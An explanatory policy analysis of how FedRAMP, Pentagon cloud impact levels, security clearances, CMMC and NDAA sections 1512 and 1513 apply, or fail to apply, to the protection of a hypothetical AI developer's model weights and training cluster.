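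FedRAMP set this limit deliberately. In an earlier draft of the rule, it proposed to exclude anything that neither handles federal information nor is likely to affect it. That is sensible for a program meant to protect the government's information. Assessing a developer's whole research operation would cost far more, and an agency would learn little from it about the safety of its own documents.

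### Controls that would help protect weights

Inside the boundary, many ordinary controls would make weights harder to steal, although several appear only in the higher classes. These are some of the most relevant in the Rev5 baselines:

| Control | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption of stored information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training staff to recognize insider threats | Yes | Yes | Yes |
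| Least privilege (no more access than a job requires) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Monitoring accounts for unusual use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Analyzing traffic for covert exfiltration | No | Yes | Yes |
| Preventing exfiltration | No | No | Yes |
| Screening the developers of components | No | No | Yes |

Stealing model weights requires exfiltration, the unauthorized movement of information out of a system. The control for preventing exfiltration appears only in Class D. For the 20x path, FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) instead includes a general indicator on limiting inbound and outbound traffic. FedRAMP added the exfiltration control to that indicator's list of related controls in October 2026, but a provider could probably satisfy the indicator with ordinary network restrictions.

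Supply-chain controls come closest to covering anything outside the authorization boundary. Classes C and D require the provider to review its suppliers, and Class D also requires developer screening. If these requirements are read broadly, a cloud company that hosted Tamarack's model would have to ask about the people who trained it. That might expose a spy among them, but it would not necessarily lead anyone to inspect the cluster where they work.

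No control title in the three baselines mentions a model or its weights, and some risks particular to weights have no obvious place in the baselines. Encryption protects a stored file, but a server normally has to decrypt the weights in memory to run the model, and the baselines have no specific control for encrypting them there. They also have no specific control that caps the total volume of data leaving a server. Because weights are so large, a cap that hardly affected text answers might stretch the copying of several terabytes over months. Distillation fits the baselines even less well because it doesn't require a break-in.

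A conscientious assessor could still apply the general controls, such as least privilege, to model weights. But the baselines protect whatever the provider has identified as important, and FedRAMP focuses providers on federal data. If Tamarack's paperwork described the weights as ordinary software, an assessor might check only that nobody had altered them.

### Effects on the rest of the company

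Certification may still improve a developer's security outside the boundary. Some of the 20x indicators cover the whole organization, such as security training for all employees, executive support and secure software development. Employees who learn to recognize fraudulent emails for their work in the enclave can presumably also recognize them when working on the training cluster. Products can also share code. In *Bringing Claude Code and Claude Cowork to government* (2026), Anthropic describes a government desktop application built on the one its commercial customers use, so a flaw that testers find in the government version may lead to a repair in both. Anthropic also requires two people to approve sensitive operations on its side of the government service. Such a rule would be a good defense against a lone insider if it covered every copy of the weights, but Anthropic describes it only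 as part of the government product.

Tillipman gives a precedent for federal purchasing rules changing commercial products. Section 508, a federal law, made agencies buy technology that people with disabilities can use, and sellers found it cheaper to make all their products accessible than to maintain separate federal versions. If the same were true of security, FedRAMP would gradually make the commercial service more secure. OpenAI says it aims to narrow the gap between its FedRAMP and commercial products, which suggests this could happen.

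The economics of security are less favorable, though. A company can write an accessibility feature once and ship it to everyone, but access restrictions slow work on every system where they apply, and they would slow researchers who experiment on a training cluster all day the most. Tamarack would also have more to document, test and report for each system it put inside the boundary. FedRAMP says its scope rules help providers draw boundaries "narrowly enough to avoid unnecessary review". Schellman, the firm that assessed Claude for Government, likewise tells clients that systems which cannot affect federal data are outside the boundary.

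Developers' choices so far suggest that they find separation more attractive. Anthropic keeps Claude for Government logically isolated from its commercial customers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* tells agencies to send API requests to a separate government address and describes additional access restrictions and fewer features. A separate address does not prove that separate servers hold the weights, but the arrangement resembles Tamarack's enclave much more than it resembles a single service for everyone. The government version includes all of OpenAI's flagship models, so any copies there are as valuable to a thief as those in the commercial service. Any extra copy a developer creates for the government is another target, even if it is well guarded.

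An agency that wants the original weights protected can still ask for this in its contract. FedRAMP notes in its definitions that an agreement with a particular agency may require a provider to protect additional data. That data could include Tamarack's weights, but they still wouldn't count as federal customer data, a term FedRAMP reserves for what agencies own. The agency would have to write its own standard for the training cluster and arrange for someone to inspect the cluster.

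## What must a developer secure before its model runs on a classified network?

FedRAMP does not cover classified information. Before Tamarack's model can be used on military secrets, the government has to approve the system that runs it, as well as each company and each person that will have access to the secrets. Journalists tend to call all these approvals "clearance", but different officials grant them based on different evidence.

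| Approval | What officials examine | Who decides | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provisional authorization | A cloud service | The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) | The company offering the service |
| Authorization to operate (ATO) | The government system that uses the service | An official in the organization that uses it | That organization, with evidence from its suppliers |
| Facility clearance | A company's ownership, managers and need for access | For Pentagon work, usually the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) | Every company with access to classified information |
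| Personnel clearance | A person's background | Usually DCSA | Every employee with access |

### Approving the system

The Pentagon assigns cloud services an impact level (IL) based mainly on how sensitive their information is. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), a guide to security requirements, describes four levels and uses FedRAMP's older names for the baselines. DISA has since revised the guide.

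| Level | Information | Baseline | Separation from other customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public and low-sensitivity information | FedRAMP Moderate | No extra requirement |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | FedRAMP Moderate plus Pentagon controls | Strong virtual separation |
| IL5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems | FedRAMP High plus Pentagon controls | Physical separation from non-federal customers |
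| IL6 | Classified information up to Secret | As IL5, plus controls for classified information | A dedicated, closed system in a facility approved for classified work |

The military's everyday chatbots run below the classified level. OpenAI announced a version of ChatGPT for GenAI.mil in February 2026. It went live there on August 31 at IL5, as did xAI's Grok, according to Vincent (2026), *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*.

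To offer a service at IL6, a provider needs a sponsor inside the Pentagon. An independent assessor tests the service, DISA staff review the results, and a DISA official grants the provisional authorization. The authorization covers only that service. As with a FedRAMP certification, each customer still needs its own ATO. According to DISA's *DoD Cloud Authorization Process* (2025), DISA judges the risk of the cloud service, while the customer's official judges the risk to the mission.

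An IL6 system would protect Tamarack's weights well. Users reach it through SIPRNet, the Pentagon's Secret network, or other approved private circuits, so an intruder can't attack it directly from the public internet. Its storage, processing and management tools have to form a closed environment. DISA expects the equipment to be a close copy of the provider's commercial service, so a provider can satisfy the rules by building a second system and leaving the commercial one unchanged.

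At IL4 and IL5, reviewers also consider how the service's management tools connect to the provider's corporate network. This is one of the few places where they might look at Tamarack's ordinary systems, although DISA gives no specific requirements for it. At IL6, the management tools are inside the closed environment, so reviewers have less reason to look outside it.

The published rules only cover systems up to Secret, and DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner SRG Overview* (2025) leaves missions above that level to other Pentagon policies. Officials also use the term "IL7", which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) describes as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. Intelligence agencies approve their own systems under Intelligence Community Directive 503, which has an official in each agency accept the risk and encourages agencies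 to reuse one another's assessments. As with an ATO, Tamarack's enclave would need this approval but its training cluster would not.

### Developer, host and integrator

A developer's model may reach military users through several companies. DISA's guide gives the example of a software service that runs on a second company's cloud in a third company's data center, and applies the relevant requirements to all three. The company that holds the Pentagon contract is responsible for all of them and must bind its subcontractors to the requirements. A software service inherits the protections of the cloud it runs on but still needs its own provisional authorization.

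Tamarack's duties therefore depend on what it sells. If it offers its own service on a host's Secret cloud, it must get that service authorized. If a host or an integrator includes the model in its own product, that company goes through the assessment, as under FedRAMP.

Claude, for example, reached classified networks inside Palantir's Maven. AWS, which hosts Anthropic's government models, has IL6 authorization for its Secret Region. In an arrangement like this, Amazon would be responsible for the servers and Palantir for the product that military staff use, and Anthropic might not need a provisional authorization of its own. The Pentagon has since moved its Maven work to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Microsoft runs a similar Secret cloud. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*,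 cleared US citizens operate it and it connects directly to SIPRNet.

These clouds save a developer from building a Secret data center, which few AI companies could do quickly. They also make the host's staff largely responsible for protecting the classified copy of the model.

### Clearing the company

A company needs a facility clearance before it can access classified information. The clearance is a judgment about a legal entity, not a building. The requirements are in part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) reproduces.

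Tamarack could get a clearance only if a government agency or a company that already has one sponsored it and showed that it needed access. DCSA would then check that Tamarack was a US company located in the United States, had a record of lawful conduct and was not under unacceptable foreign influence. Its senior manager, its security officer and the official in charge of its insider-threat program would each need a personal clearance. If Tamarack wanted to keep classified material on its own premises, DCSA would also have to approve its ability to protect that material. Tamarack would not need that approval if its staff did all their classified work at a government site or in a host's facility.

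If Tamarack signs a classified contract as the prime contractor, it needs a clearance even if subcontractors do all the classified work. But it could hand its weights to a cleared integrator and never see a classified document. It would then have no need for access, which would make it ineligible for a clearance. In principle, a model can run on a Secret network even if the government has never cleared the company that trained it.

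The agency must also attach a security specification to any contract or agreement that involves classified access, including an OT. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Security classification requirements and guidance* requires the specification to identify the classified information involved and where the company may store it. It would list the training cluster only if classified information were going there.

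An agency can't get around this by classifying the original weights. Under Executive Order 13526, officials may classify only information that the government owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it. Tamarack trained its model at its own expense for its own customers, so the weights would not normally qualify, however much damage their theft might do. A version that Tamarack fine-tuned for the Pentagon on Secret data would probably qualify.

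### Foreign investors and the separate subsidiary

Before clearing a company, DCSA reviews it for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The company completes a form about its foreign interests. Reviewers consider who owns the company, directly or through parent companies, and whether a foreign government has a stake. eCFR's *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)* lists minority stakes among the factors, along with any record of espionage against US targets and the sensitivity of the information the company would receive.

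Suppose that Tamarack sets up a subsidiary, Tamarack Federal, to sign its classified contracts, and that a foreign investment fund owns 8 percent of the parent. The fund's stake is still relevant, because reviewers have to consider the ultimate parent. The remedy, however, depends on how much power the fund has:

- If it cannot appoint a director, a board resolution may be enough. The board names the investor, certifies that it will have no access to classified information, and repeats the certification every year.
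- If it has a board seat but not control, the company can sign a security control agreement, which puts at least one cleared US citizen on the board as an outside director.
- If it controls the company, the options include a special security agreement, which denies it a majority on the board, and a proxy agreement or voting trust, which passes its votes to cleared US citizens.

The fund's 8 percent stake, with no board seat, would probably require only a resolution. The resolution would keep the fund away from the Pentagon's classified information, but Tamarack could still give the fund's staff a tour of the training cluster or a detailed briefing on the next model. The review treats foreign influence as a threat to classified information and to the performance of classified contracts, and an investor that wanted the commercial model would threaten neither.

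When a foreign investor has a board seat or control, the government can also require an electronic communications plan and a technology control plan. The first includes a diagram of every network the cleared company shares with the foreign owner or its affiliates. The second restricts what employees who are not US citizens can see. It also covers information that needs an export license, so it could cover model weights if export rules did. These plans are the parts of the review most likely to affect a developer's ordinary operations, but a company with only small, passive foreign investors may never need either.

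Doing the classified work through a subsidiary, Tamarack Federal, could spare Tamarack most of the changes that a clearance would require. Officials assess a parent and its subsidiary separately. Normally the parent needs a clearance at least as high as the subsidiary's, but if the subsidiary does all the classified work, officials may formally exclude the parent from access instead of clearing it. They must still consider any information about the parent that bears on the risk, so Tamarack Federal could not conceal the parent's investors from reviewers. The rules also list physical or organizational separation of the classified business as a way to address foreign influence that does not come from ownership.

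Public-sector companies signed for OpenAI and Google in 2025, but their names do not show whether DCSA cleared the parent companies, excluded them or treated them in some other way.

Strict separation makes it harder for the parent's researchers to help with problems on the classified network. A parent and subsidiary can share classified information only if both have clearances, and a company can request personal clearances only for its own employees and consultants. If the model in the enclave failed in a way that only one of the parent's researchers understood, Tamarack Federal would have to hire that person or engage them as a consultant before they could investigate with classified data. A developer that often needed its researchers' help might prefer to clear the parent, but that clearance would cover the handling of classified information and would not set a standard for the training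 cluster.

A pending change to the defense purchasing rules, DFARS Case 2021-D011, may soon widen foreign ownership review of defense contractors. CODSIA (2026), a coalition of industry associations that includes software and technology groups, responded that such a review should identify and reduce risks, not shut out companies with lawful foreign investors or owners from allied countries.

### Clearing the staff

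Before seeing classified information, an employee needs a favorable government decision after a background investigation, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know the particular information. The government then keeps checking the person's records, and the employer must provide insider-threat training every year. These safeguards would all be useful for researchers who can copy frontier weights. But under the industrial security rule, companies must request clearances for as few people as the work requires and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees". Tamarack therefore could not have the government vet its whole research staff as a precaution.

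People who are not US citizens can receive only limited access to classified information, and only in rare cases when they have unusual skills that a contract urgently needs and no suitable citizen is available. This access never extends to Top Secret or intelligence information. A developer with an international research staff would therefore have to choose its classified team from only part of that staff. The others could keep working with the original weights, because the rule restricts access to classified information, not to the weights.

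DISA's June 2026 revision of its cloud rules widened the group that needs vetting. *DoW CSP SRG V1R7* (2026), by InfusionPoints, which sells compliance services, explains that the revision requires a Tier 3 investigation, the type used for Secret clearances, for all provider staff with access to IL4, IL5 or IL6 systems. It treats anyone with such access as an administrator, which could include developers, outside vendors and engineers on call at night. Passing the investigation does not grant a clearance, and IL6 staff also need US citizenship and eligibility for classified access.

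This could affect Tamarack's other systems. If the engineers who repair the commercial service also answer emergency calls from the IL5 service, they would all need investigations, and the government would have vetted people who can reach two copies of the weights. Tamarack could avoid the extra investigations by giving the government service its own small team. InfusionPoints advises providers to trace this kind of shared support and to record missing investigations in a plan with deadlines, since government delays may prevent them from complying at once.

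### Moving a copy into the enclave

Suppose Tamarack supplies its model to an integrator whose product runs in a host's Secret cloud. An engineer first exports a copy of the weights from the training cluster. None of the approvals determines who may read the original weights, how many copies the engineer can make, or whether a second person must consent. Those rules come from Tamarack's own policies and any terms the buyer has negotiated.

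The copy, still an unclassified commercial file, then has to travel to the host, perhaps over an encrypted connection or on an encrypted drive. If it passes through an authorized government cloud on the way, that cloud's controls protect it there, but they don't cover it while it waits on one of Tamarack's ordinary servers. A careless developer could leave the file on that server for months after the delivery.

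Next, the file has to move onto the Secret system. Cleared staff would typically scan it for malicious code and compare its digital fingerprint with one that Tamarack had supplied. A match shows that nobody altered the file in transit, but not whether anyone copied it.

Once inside, the weights have all the IL6 protections: a closed network, an approved facility, cleared operators and physical separation from commercial customers. Tamarack's engineers cannot log in from their usual offices, and anyone sent to work on the system needs a clearance. If the Pentagon fine-tunes the model on Secret data, Tamarack probably cannot bring the result back to its training cluster.

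A developer must export a new copy of the model to the classified enclave each time it updates the service there, which may be every month. A spy among the people who prepare those exports could steal the model without entering the enclave. Tamarack and its buyer could reduce this risk by agreeing to terms that the standard approvals don't include, such as requiring two people to authorize each export and deleting the intermediate copies.

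### The agreements of May 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put commercial AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX (which now includes xAI) and Reflection, a startup backed by NVIDIA. Oracle joined later that day. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the purpose as "lawful operational use" and says that all eight will provide resources to deploy their products at IL6 and IL7.

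The announcement describes agreements to deploy the companies' AI on these networks, though Breaking Defense reported that the AI was now "approved" for them. An agreement does not replace a provisional authorization or an ATO. A Pentagon spokesperson told the outlet that some of the companies were already under contract and others were still settling the details. The announcement gave no prices and no date for the models' availability.

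The eight companies also have different things to protect. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, described the group as a mix of open-source providers, companies with proprietary models, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Weight theft would be most serious for a developer like OpenAI, which keeps its weights secret. If a company publishes its weights, anyone can download them, so the Pentagon's main worry would be tampering. An infrastructure company may be guarding another company's weights.

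The Pentagon's announcement calls the AI "secure" but contains no security terms. It does not mention who must hold a facility clearance, how the companies should deliver their model weights, or whether anyone will inspect their training systems. The contracts may cover some of these matters, and the standard rules for classified information apply regardless.

Senator Elizabeth Warren complained to Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth in a July 6 letter that the Pentagon had provided "virtually no details regarding contractual specifics" (Warren, 2026). She asked for the full text of all eight agreements by July 20, including changes proposed during negotiations. She also asked whether the terms were the same for every company, and why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. Her other questions were mostly about surveillance, autonomous weapons and the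 accuracy of the models. She did not ask how the companies protect their weights, but the full contracts would show whether the Pentagon had negotiated any protection for them.

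## Do the cybersecurity rules for defense contractors cover an AI developer's own systems?

Most defense contractors never see classified information, but many keep unclassified designs, test results and maintenance data that would be useful to a foreign military. The Pentagon has separate security rules for the computers that hold this material. Unlike FedRAMP, these rules apply to a company's internal systems, but only to those that hold the government's information, so they could cover Tamarack's training cluster only if such information were kept there. In December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to write requirements for AI that also address the danger posed by a stolen model, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published any yet.

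### Controlled unclassified information

The stricter contractor rules protect controlled unclassified information (CUI). Federal regulations (32 CFR Part 2002) limit the term to information that the government, or someone acting on its behalf, creates or possesses. The definition excludes information in a company's own systems that the company neither received from an agency nor created for one.

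This exclusion normally covers the weights of Tamarack's model, which officials normally can't classify either. As a result, a repair manual for a military radar can be CUI even though far more valuable weights are not. Export controls would not necessarily change this. The official list of CUI categories includes export-controlled information, but the exclusion still applies to a company's own files.

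Contractors often can't tell which information they must protect. *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform* (Harper, 2026) reports that the office of the Pentagon's chief information officer acknowledged complaints about "inconsistent" marking of CUI. *Federal acquisition rewrite leaves cybersecurity confusion unresolved* (Kyzer, 2026) argues that the new purchasing rules still leave unclear what contractors must protect and who is responsible for identifying it. If the Pentagon sent Tamarack an unmarked sensitive dataset, an engineer might load it onto the training cluster without realizing that any rules applied.

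### The safeguarding clause

The main defense clause on this subject is DFARS 252.204-7012, though its number may change as the Pentagon rewrites its purchasing rules. The clause requires a company to protect every internal system that handles controlled unclassified information (CUI) connected with the contract. The company must also report cyber incidents affecting those systems within 72 hours of discovering them, and pass the same duties on to subcontractors that handle the information.

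The protection must meet NIST SP 800-171. The Pentagon still uses Revision 2, which has 110 requirements, although NIST replaced it in 2024. Companies must, for example, limit each user's access, keep logs of activity and use more than a password for important logins. The standard is meant to keep information confidential, so most of these measures would also make weights harder to steal if Tamarack applied them to the training cluster.

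Cloud services that a contractor runs on the government's behalf fall under the Pentagon's cloud rules instead. FedRAMP and the impact levels would therefore apply to the government enclave, while SP 800-171 would apply to the laptops and file servers where Tamarack's staff keep the Pentagon's datasets and briefing papers. The duty to report incidents is similarly limited. If a spy copied the weights from a training cluster that held no CUI, the clause would not normally require Tamarack to tell the Pentagon.

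The clause can affect the commercial service through Tamarack's other customers. If an aircraft manufacturer wants to let its engineers paste CUI into a chatbot, it must choose a cloud service with protection equivalent to FedRAMP Moderate. Many defense contractors are under the same rule, so Tamarack has a commercial reason to offer a service that qualifies, even if only as a separate version.

For CUI in critical programs, a companion standard, SP 800-172, adds protections against well-resourced attackers such as foreign intelligence services. Its 2021 edition has 35 requirements, including actively searching for intruders and having two people approve sensitive operations. These would suit a training cluster well, but they too apply only if the cluster holds government information.

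### The three CMMC levels

For years, contractors mostly vouched for their own compliance. The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's scheme for checking it. Its lowest level covers federal contract information, a broad category of non-public material that the government provides or a company generates for the government under a contract.

| Level | Information on the company's systems | Requirements | Assessment under the original plan |
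|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Federal contract information | 15, from the basic safeguarding rule of 2016 | By the company, every year |
| 2 | CUI | The 110 in SP 800-171 | By the company or an independent assessor, every three years |
| 3 | CUI in the most sensitive programs | The same 110 and 24 from SP 800-172 | By government assessors, every three years |

The 24 extra requirements at Level 3 leave out two-person approval, which would be among the most useful safeguards against an insider who wanted to copy model weights.

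The Pentagon planned to introduce CMMC in four phases. Phase 1 began on November 10, 2025, and mainly involved self-assessments. Independent assessments for Level 2 were to start on November 10, 2026, and government assessments for Level 3 a year later. CMMC was to be in all applicable contracts from November 2028. In July 2026, however, the Pentagon suspended Phase 2 and began a 60-day review (Wakeman 2026, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*). Contractors must still protect CUI, and the Pentagon can still require self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2, according to *CMMC* (Alspach 2026).

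Cost was the main reason for the pause. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, said that CMMC had hit small and medium-sized businesses "inappropriately hard". The Pentagon received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and by her account over half supported a pause and some reform. *EDUCAUSE Responds to CMMC Program Review* (Cummings, 2026) describes how universities similarly asked for more flexible rules. On October 27, Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported that the Pentagon's task force had outlined short- and medium-term changes. A frontier developer can afford an assessment much more easily than a small machine shop, but the pause applies to both.

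Davies also complained that CMMC was "all about … data" and did nothing for the machinery on a manufacturer's production line. Like that machinery, a training cluster produces what the Pentagon buys, but an assessor examines it only if it handles the government's information or helps protect the systems that do. Tamarack could therefore keep its CUI on only a few machines and reach Level 2, or even Level 3, without having its training cluster assessed.

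### Military data and fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning on military data could bring a training cluster under these rules. If Tamarack fine-tunes a copy of its model on radar maintenance records marked as CUI, the system it uses has to meet SP 800-171. Tamarack therefore has a reason to do this work outside its training cluster.

It is less clear whether the fine-tuned weights would be CUI. The safeguarding clause covers information that a contractor develops in performing a contract, if it fits a CUI category. One category is technical information with a military application, which can include software. A model that diagnoses radar faults might fit, especially if users could extract the original records from it. But the definitions do not mention model weights, so officials would have to decide how to treat them. The original weights would remain an ordinary commercial file in any case, because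 Tamarack had them before it received the Pentagon's data. A spy who stole the original weights would get everything except the radar training.

CUI could also reach the training cluster by mistake. If the model in the enclave kept failing on one type of document, an engineer might copy an example to the cluster to test a fix. A single marked document would bring the cluster under the rules. A careful developer would prohibit such copying, and the ban would protect the Pentagon's information but also keep the cluster outside the rules.

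### Off-the-shelf products and prototype agreements

Neither the safeguarding clause nor CMMC applies to contracts solely for commercially available off-the-shelf products, which a company sells in substantial quantities on the open market and supplies to the government unmodified. A standard license for Tamarack's software might qualify, but a government version with its own servers and restricted features probably would not. The legal definition also refers to items of supply, so it is doubtful whether a hosted AI service can qualify. Other commercial products and services have no exemption. If Tamarack receives no government information, though, lacking the exemption makes little difference.

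Under an other transaction (OT) agreement, such as those signed with frontier developers in 2025, officials should still require a company that handles controlled unclassified information (CUI) to meet NIST SP 800-171. The parties would normally have to negotiate other parts of the defense rules, such as the duty to report cyber incidents within 72 hours.

### What section 1513 requires

Congress took a different approach in section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 defense authorization act, which became law on December 18, 2025. The Secretary of Defense must develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security practices for the AI that the Pentagon acquires, and then require companies to follow it. The text is in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025).

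The statute defines the technology broadly, to include any AI system that the Pentagon has acquired and "all associated components involved in the development and deployment lifecycle". It names model weights, source code, training data, and the methods and algorithms used to develop the system. The statute applies to companies that develop, deploy, store or host such technology under a "contract or other agreement" with the Pentagon. The words "other agreement" bring in OTs.

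The framework must address the theft and accidental exposure of AI systems, as well as tampering, data poisoning and counterfeit parts. It must also cover staff training, continuous monitoring and incident reporting. The passage on insider threats refers to the Pentagon's own workforce, but since the list is not exhaustive, the framework could also cover threats from a developer's researchers, who have the best opportunity to copy weights.

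Under the existing contractor rules, the level of protection depends on the sensitivity of the government's information, whereas Section 1513 makes it proportional to the national security or foreign policy risks of the technology "being stolen or tampered with". A program that sorts invoices would therefore need much less protection than a frontier model, even if both handled the same documents. Section 1513's framework must give priority to the most capable systems, which attackers are likely to want most. Its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that of national security systems, which include classified networks. For a training cluster, this could mean drastic changes, such as strict isolation and limits on who may work there.

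Congress also gave developers some grounds for objecting to such a change. As far as practicable, the Pentagon must tailor its requirements narrowly to the technology and to what the company does with it, so a company that only hosts a model might have different duties from the one that trained it. The Secretary must weigh the benefits of better security against the drawbacks of slowing AI development, though the statute leaves that balance to the Secretary. Where feasible, the extra requirements for the most capable systems should be suitable for all of the Pentagon's software, although they may include AI-specific components.

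The framework is to draw on NIST's SP 800 series and extend existing Pentagon schemes, including CMMC. To make it binding, the Secretary must amend the DFARS "or take other similar action". The second option is useful because a DFARS amendment would not automatically apply to other transaction agreements (OTs), for which the Pentagon could issue separate instructions.

The advocacy group ARI, which lobbied for the AI security requirements, argues in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that they give vendors a market incentive to guard against model theft. *CMMC for AI?* (2026), from the law firm Crowell, suggests that the Pentagon's terms may become de facto standards across the industry. Both predictions depend on what the Pentagon writes into the framework.

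### Tamarack under section 1513

Suppose the Pentagon has implemented section 1513 and buys access to Tamarack's model under an OT, with Tamarack running the enclave. The new requirements would clearly apply to the enclave, but Tamarack might dispute whether they applied to the training cluster.

The Pentagon could argue that the weights on the cluster are the weights of the system it acquired, since the copies are identical. The definition also refers to the system's development, which took place on the cluster.

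Tamarack could answer that the statute covers companies that do the listed work "under" an agreement with the Pentagon, and that it developed the model earlier and on its own account. On this reading, it would have to meet the Pentagon's security requirements for hosting the model but not for training it. It could also argue that the framework's stated purpose is to reduce risks to the Pentagon from using AI, and that the theft of a commercial copy would not make the Pentagon's own use any riskier. The argument about purpose seems weak, because Congress told the Pentagon to consider the national security and foreign policy risks of theft. The argument about earlier development is harder to dismiss, and the Pentagon would need to address it explicitly in the contract clause.

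Section 1513 covers systems that the Pentagon has acquired, so Tamarack's next model would be outside it until the Pentagon bought access. For some months, Tamarack's most capable model could have less legal protection than the one it was about to replace. Security measures for the older weights would protect both models if they were on the same cluster, but Tamarack could move the older weights elsewhere.

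If an integrator sold the model to the Pentagon, Tamarack might have no agreement with the Pentagon and would then fall outside the statute's definition of a covered company. The integrator would be covered, but section 1513 does not require covered companies to bind their suppliers. To reach Tamarack, the Pentagon would have to add that requirement, known as a flow-down, to the contract clause.

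The table compares the two sets of rules, assuming that Tamarack has a direct agreement with the Pentagon.

| System | Existing contractor rules | Section 1513, once in force |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Apply only if government information is on it | Arguably apply to the weights of any model the Pentagon has acquired |
| Commercial service | Apply only if it handles government information, including CUI from other contractors | Arguably apply, because the service holds a copy of the same weights |
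| Government enclave | Refer to the Pentagon's cloud rules | Apply |

Even on the broadest reading, section 1513 covers only sales to the Pentagon. If Tamarack sold its model only to civilian agencies, it would have no duties under the section.

### Section 1512 and the missing framework

The same act also requires the Pentagon to improve its own practices. Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Secretary 180 days to develop and implement a department-wide policy on AI cybersecurity. The policy must address model tampering, supply-chain attacks, model extraction (in which an attacker tries to rebuild a model from its answers) and serialization attacks (which hide malicious code in the file that stores a model).

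This policy would guide the officials who test, approve and monitor the Pentagon's AI. It would affect Tamarack only if those officials demanded more from their suppliers. Section 1512 also requires a report to Congress on gaps in the Pentagon's AI security and any new legal powers it needs. In that report, the Pentagon could say whether it believes it can already impose requirements on a developer's training cluster.

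The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes two measures in the act that concern the security of AI models. A Pentagon team will write a common framework for assessing models, including security requirements, and the National Security Agency must produce guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. Neither measure by itself requires a developer to change its systems.

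The section 1512 policy and a status update on section 1513 were due by June 16, 2026, and the section 1512 report was due by August 31. *Binders won't stop bullets*, a July opinion article in the Washington Examiner, noted that the June date for the status update had passed. But such updates go to congressional committees and often stay unpublished, so the Pentagon could have met both reporting deadlines without any public sign.

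As of early December 2026, the Pentagon did not appear to have published the section 1513 framework or a proposed DFARS rule to implement it. Crowell points out that Congress did not set a deadline for either. CMMC took years to go from an act of Congress to a requirement in contracts.

The suspension of CMMC's second phase may further delay the AI framework, because Congress told the Pentagon to build it on schemes such as CMMC, which the Pentagon is now redesigning. Davies wants to replace occasional checks with continuous ones, according to Harper. Continuous checks would suit a training cluster, where the researchers, software and models change often, but someone would first have to decide that the cluster falls within the scheme's scope. The delay need not mean that the Pentagon opposes the framework, since Lawfare identifies the cybersecurity of AI as a subject on which the Pentagon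 and Congress appear to agree.

### Proposals for 2027

Congress was still working on the next defense authorization act in December 2026. An early House subcommittee draft, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, would have created a program to track AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Pentagon and a framework for quickly approving and deploying AI models on its platforms. The committee's summary of that draft lists no change to section 1513.

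Other proposals could affect how easily the Pentagon implements section 1513. A House version listed by Bill Sponsor, a legislation-tracking site, has a section on reducing the backlog of unfinished DFARS rules, which might speed up an AI clause. Another section would limit certain contract clauses for commercial products and services, which might make it harder to impose an AI clause on an ordinary AI purchase. The Senate version, Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), includes a section on reporting about OTs. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), in its text of December 8, includes a pilot program for automated tools that monitor the security of data in AI systems.

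A separate Senate bill is aimed more directly at developers. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, describes the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, proposed by Jim Banks, a Republican, and Gillibrand, a Democrat. It would require companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more to tell the Pentagon who has access to their model weights and training, and what security measures they use. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that this information was still accurate and complete. They would also have to report the theft of weights within 72 hours of discovering it, and material vulnerabilities within seven days of establishing that they were material.

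The $100 million threshold could be hard to apply. All four 2025 agreements would meet it if it referred to their ceilings, but none would if it referred to the money committed at signing.

The bill would give the Pentagon information about the training cluster that neither CMMC nor the safeguarding clause normally provides. Reporting would be compulsory, but following the accompanying security guidance would be voluntary, so Tamarack could meet its reporting duties by accurately disclosing that several hundred researchers can copy its weights, without restricting their access.

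## How far do contract terms reach into commercial model development?

In this example, Tamarack sells agencies only the service in its government enclave, keeps government information off its other two systems, and has signed an agreement with the Pentagon in its own name. The table shows which systems each set of rules would cover. FedRAMP, classified accreditation and CMMC all define their scope by the government's information, while section 1513 defines its scope by the AI system that the Pentagon acquires.

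| Tamarack's system | FedRAMP | Classified accreditation | CMMC | Section 1513 framework, once in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unsettled |
| Commercial service | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Unsettled |
| Government enclave | Covered | Covered, if it handles classified information | Not covered (the Pentagon's cloud rules apply instead) | Covered |

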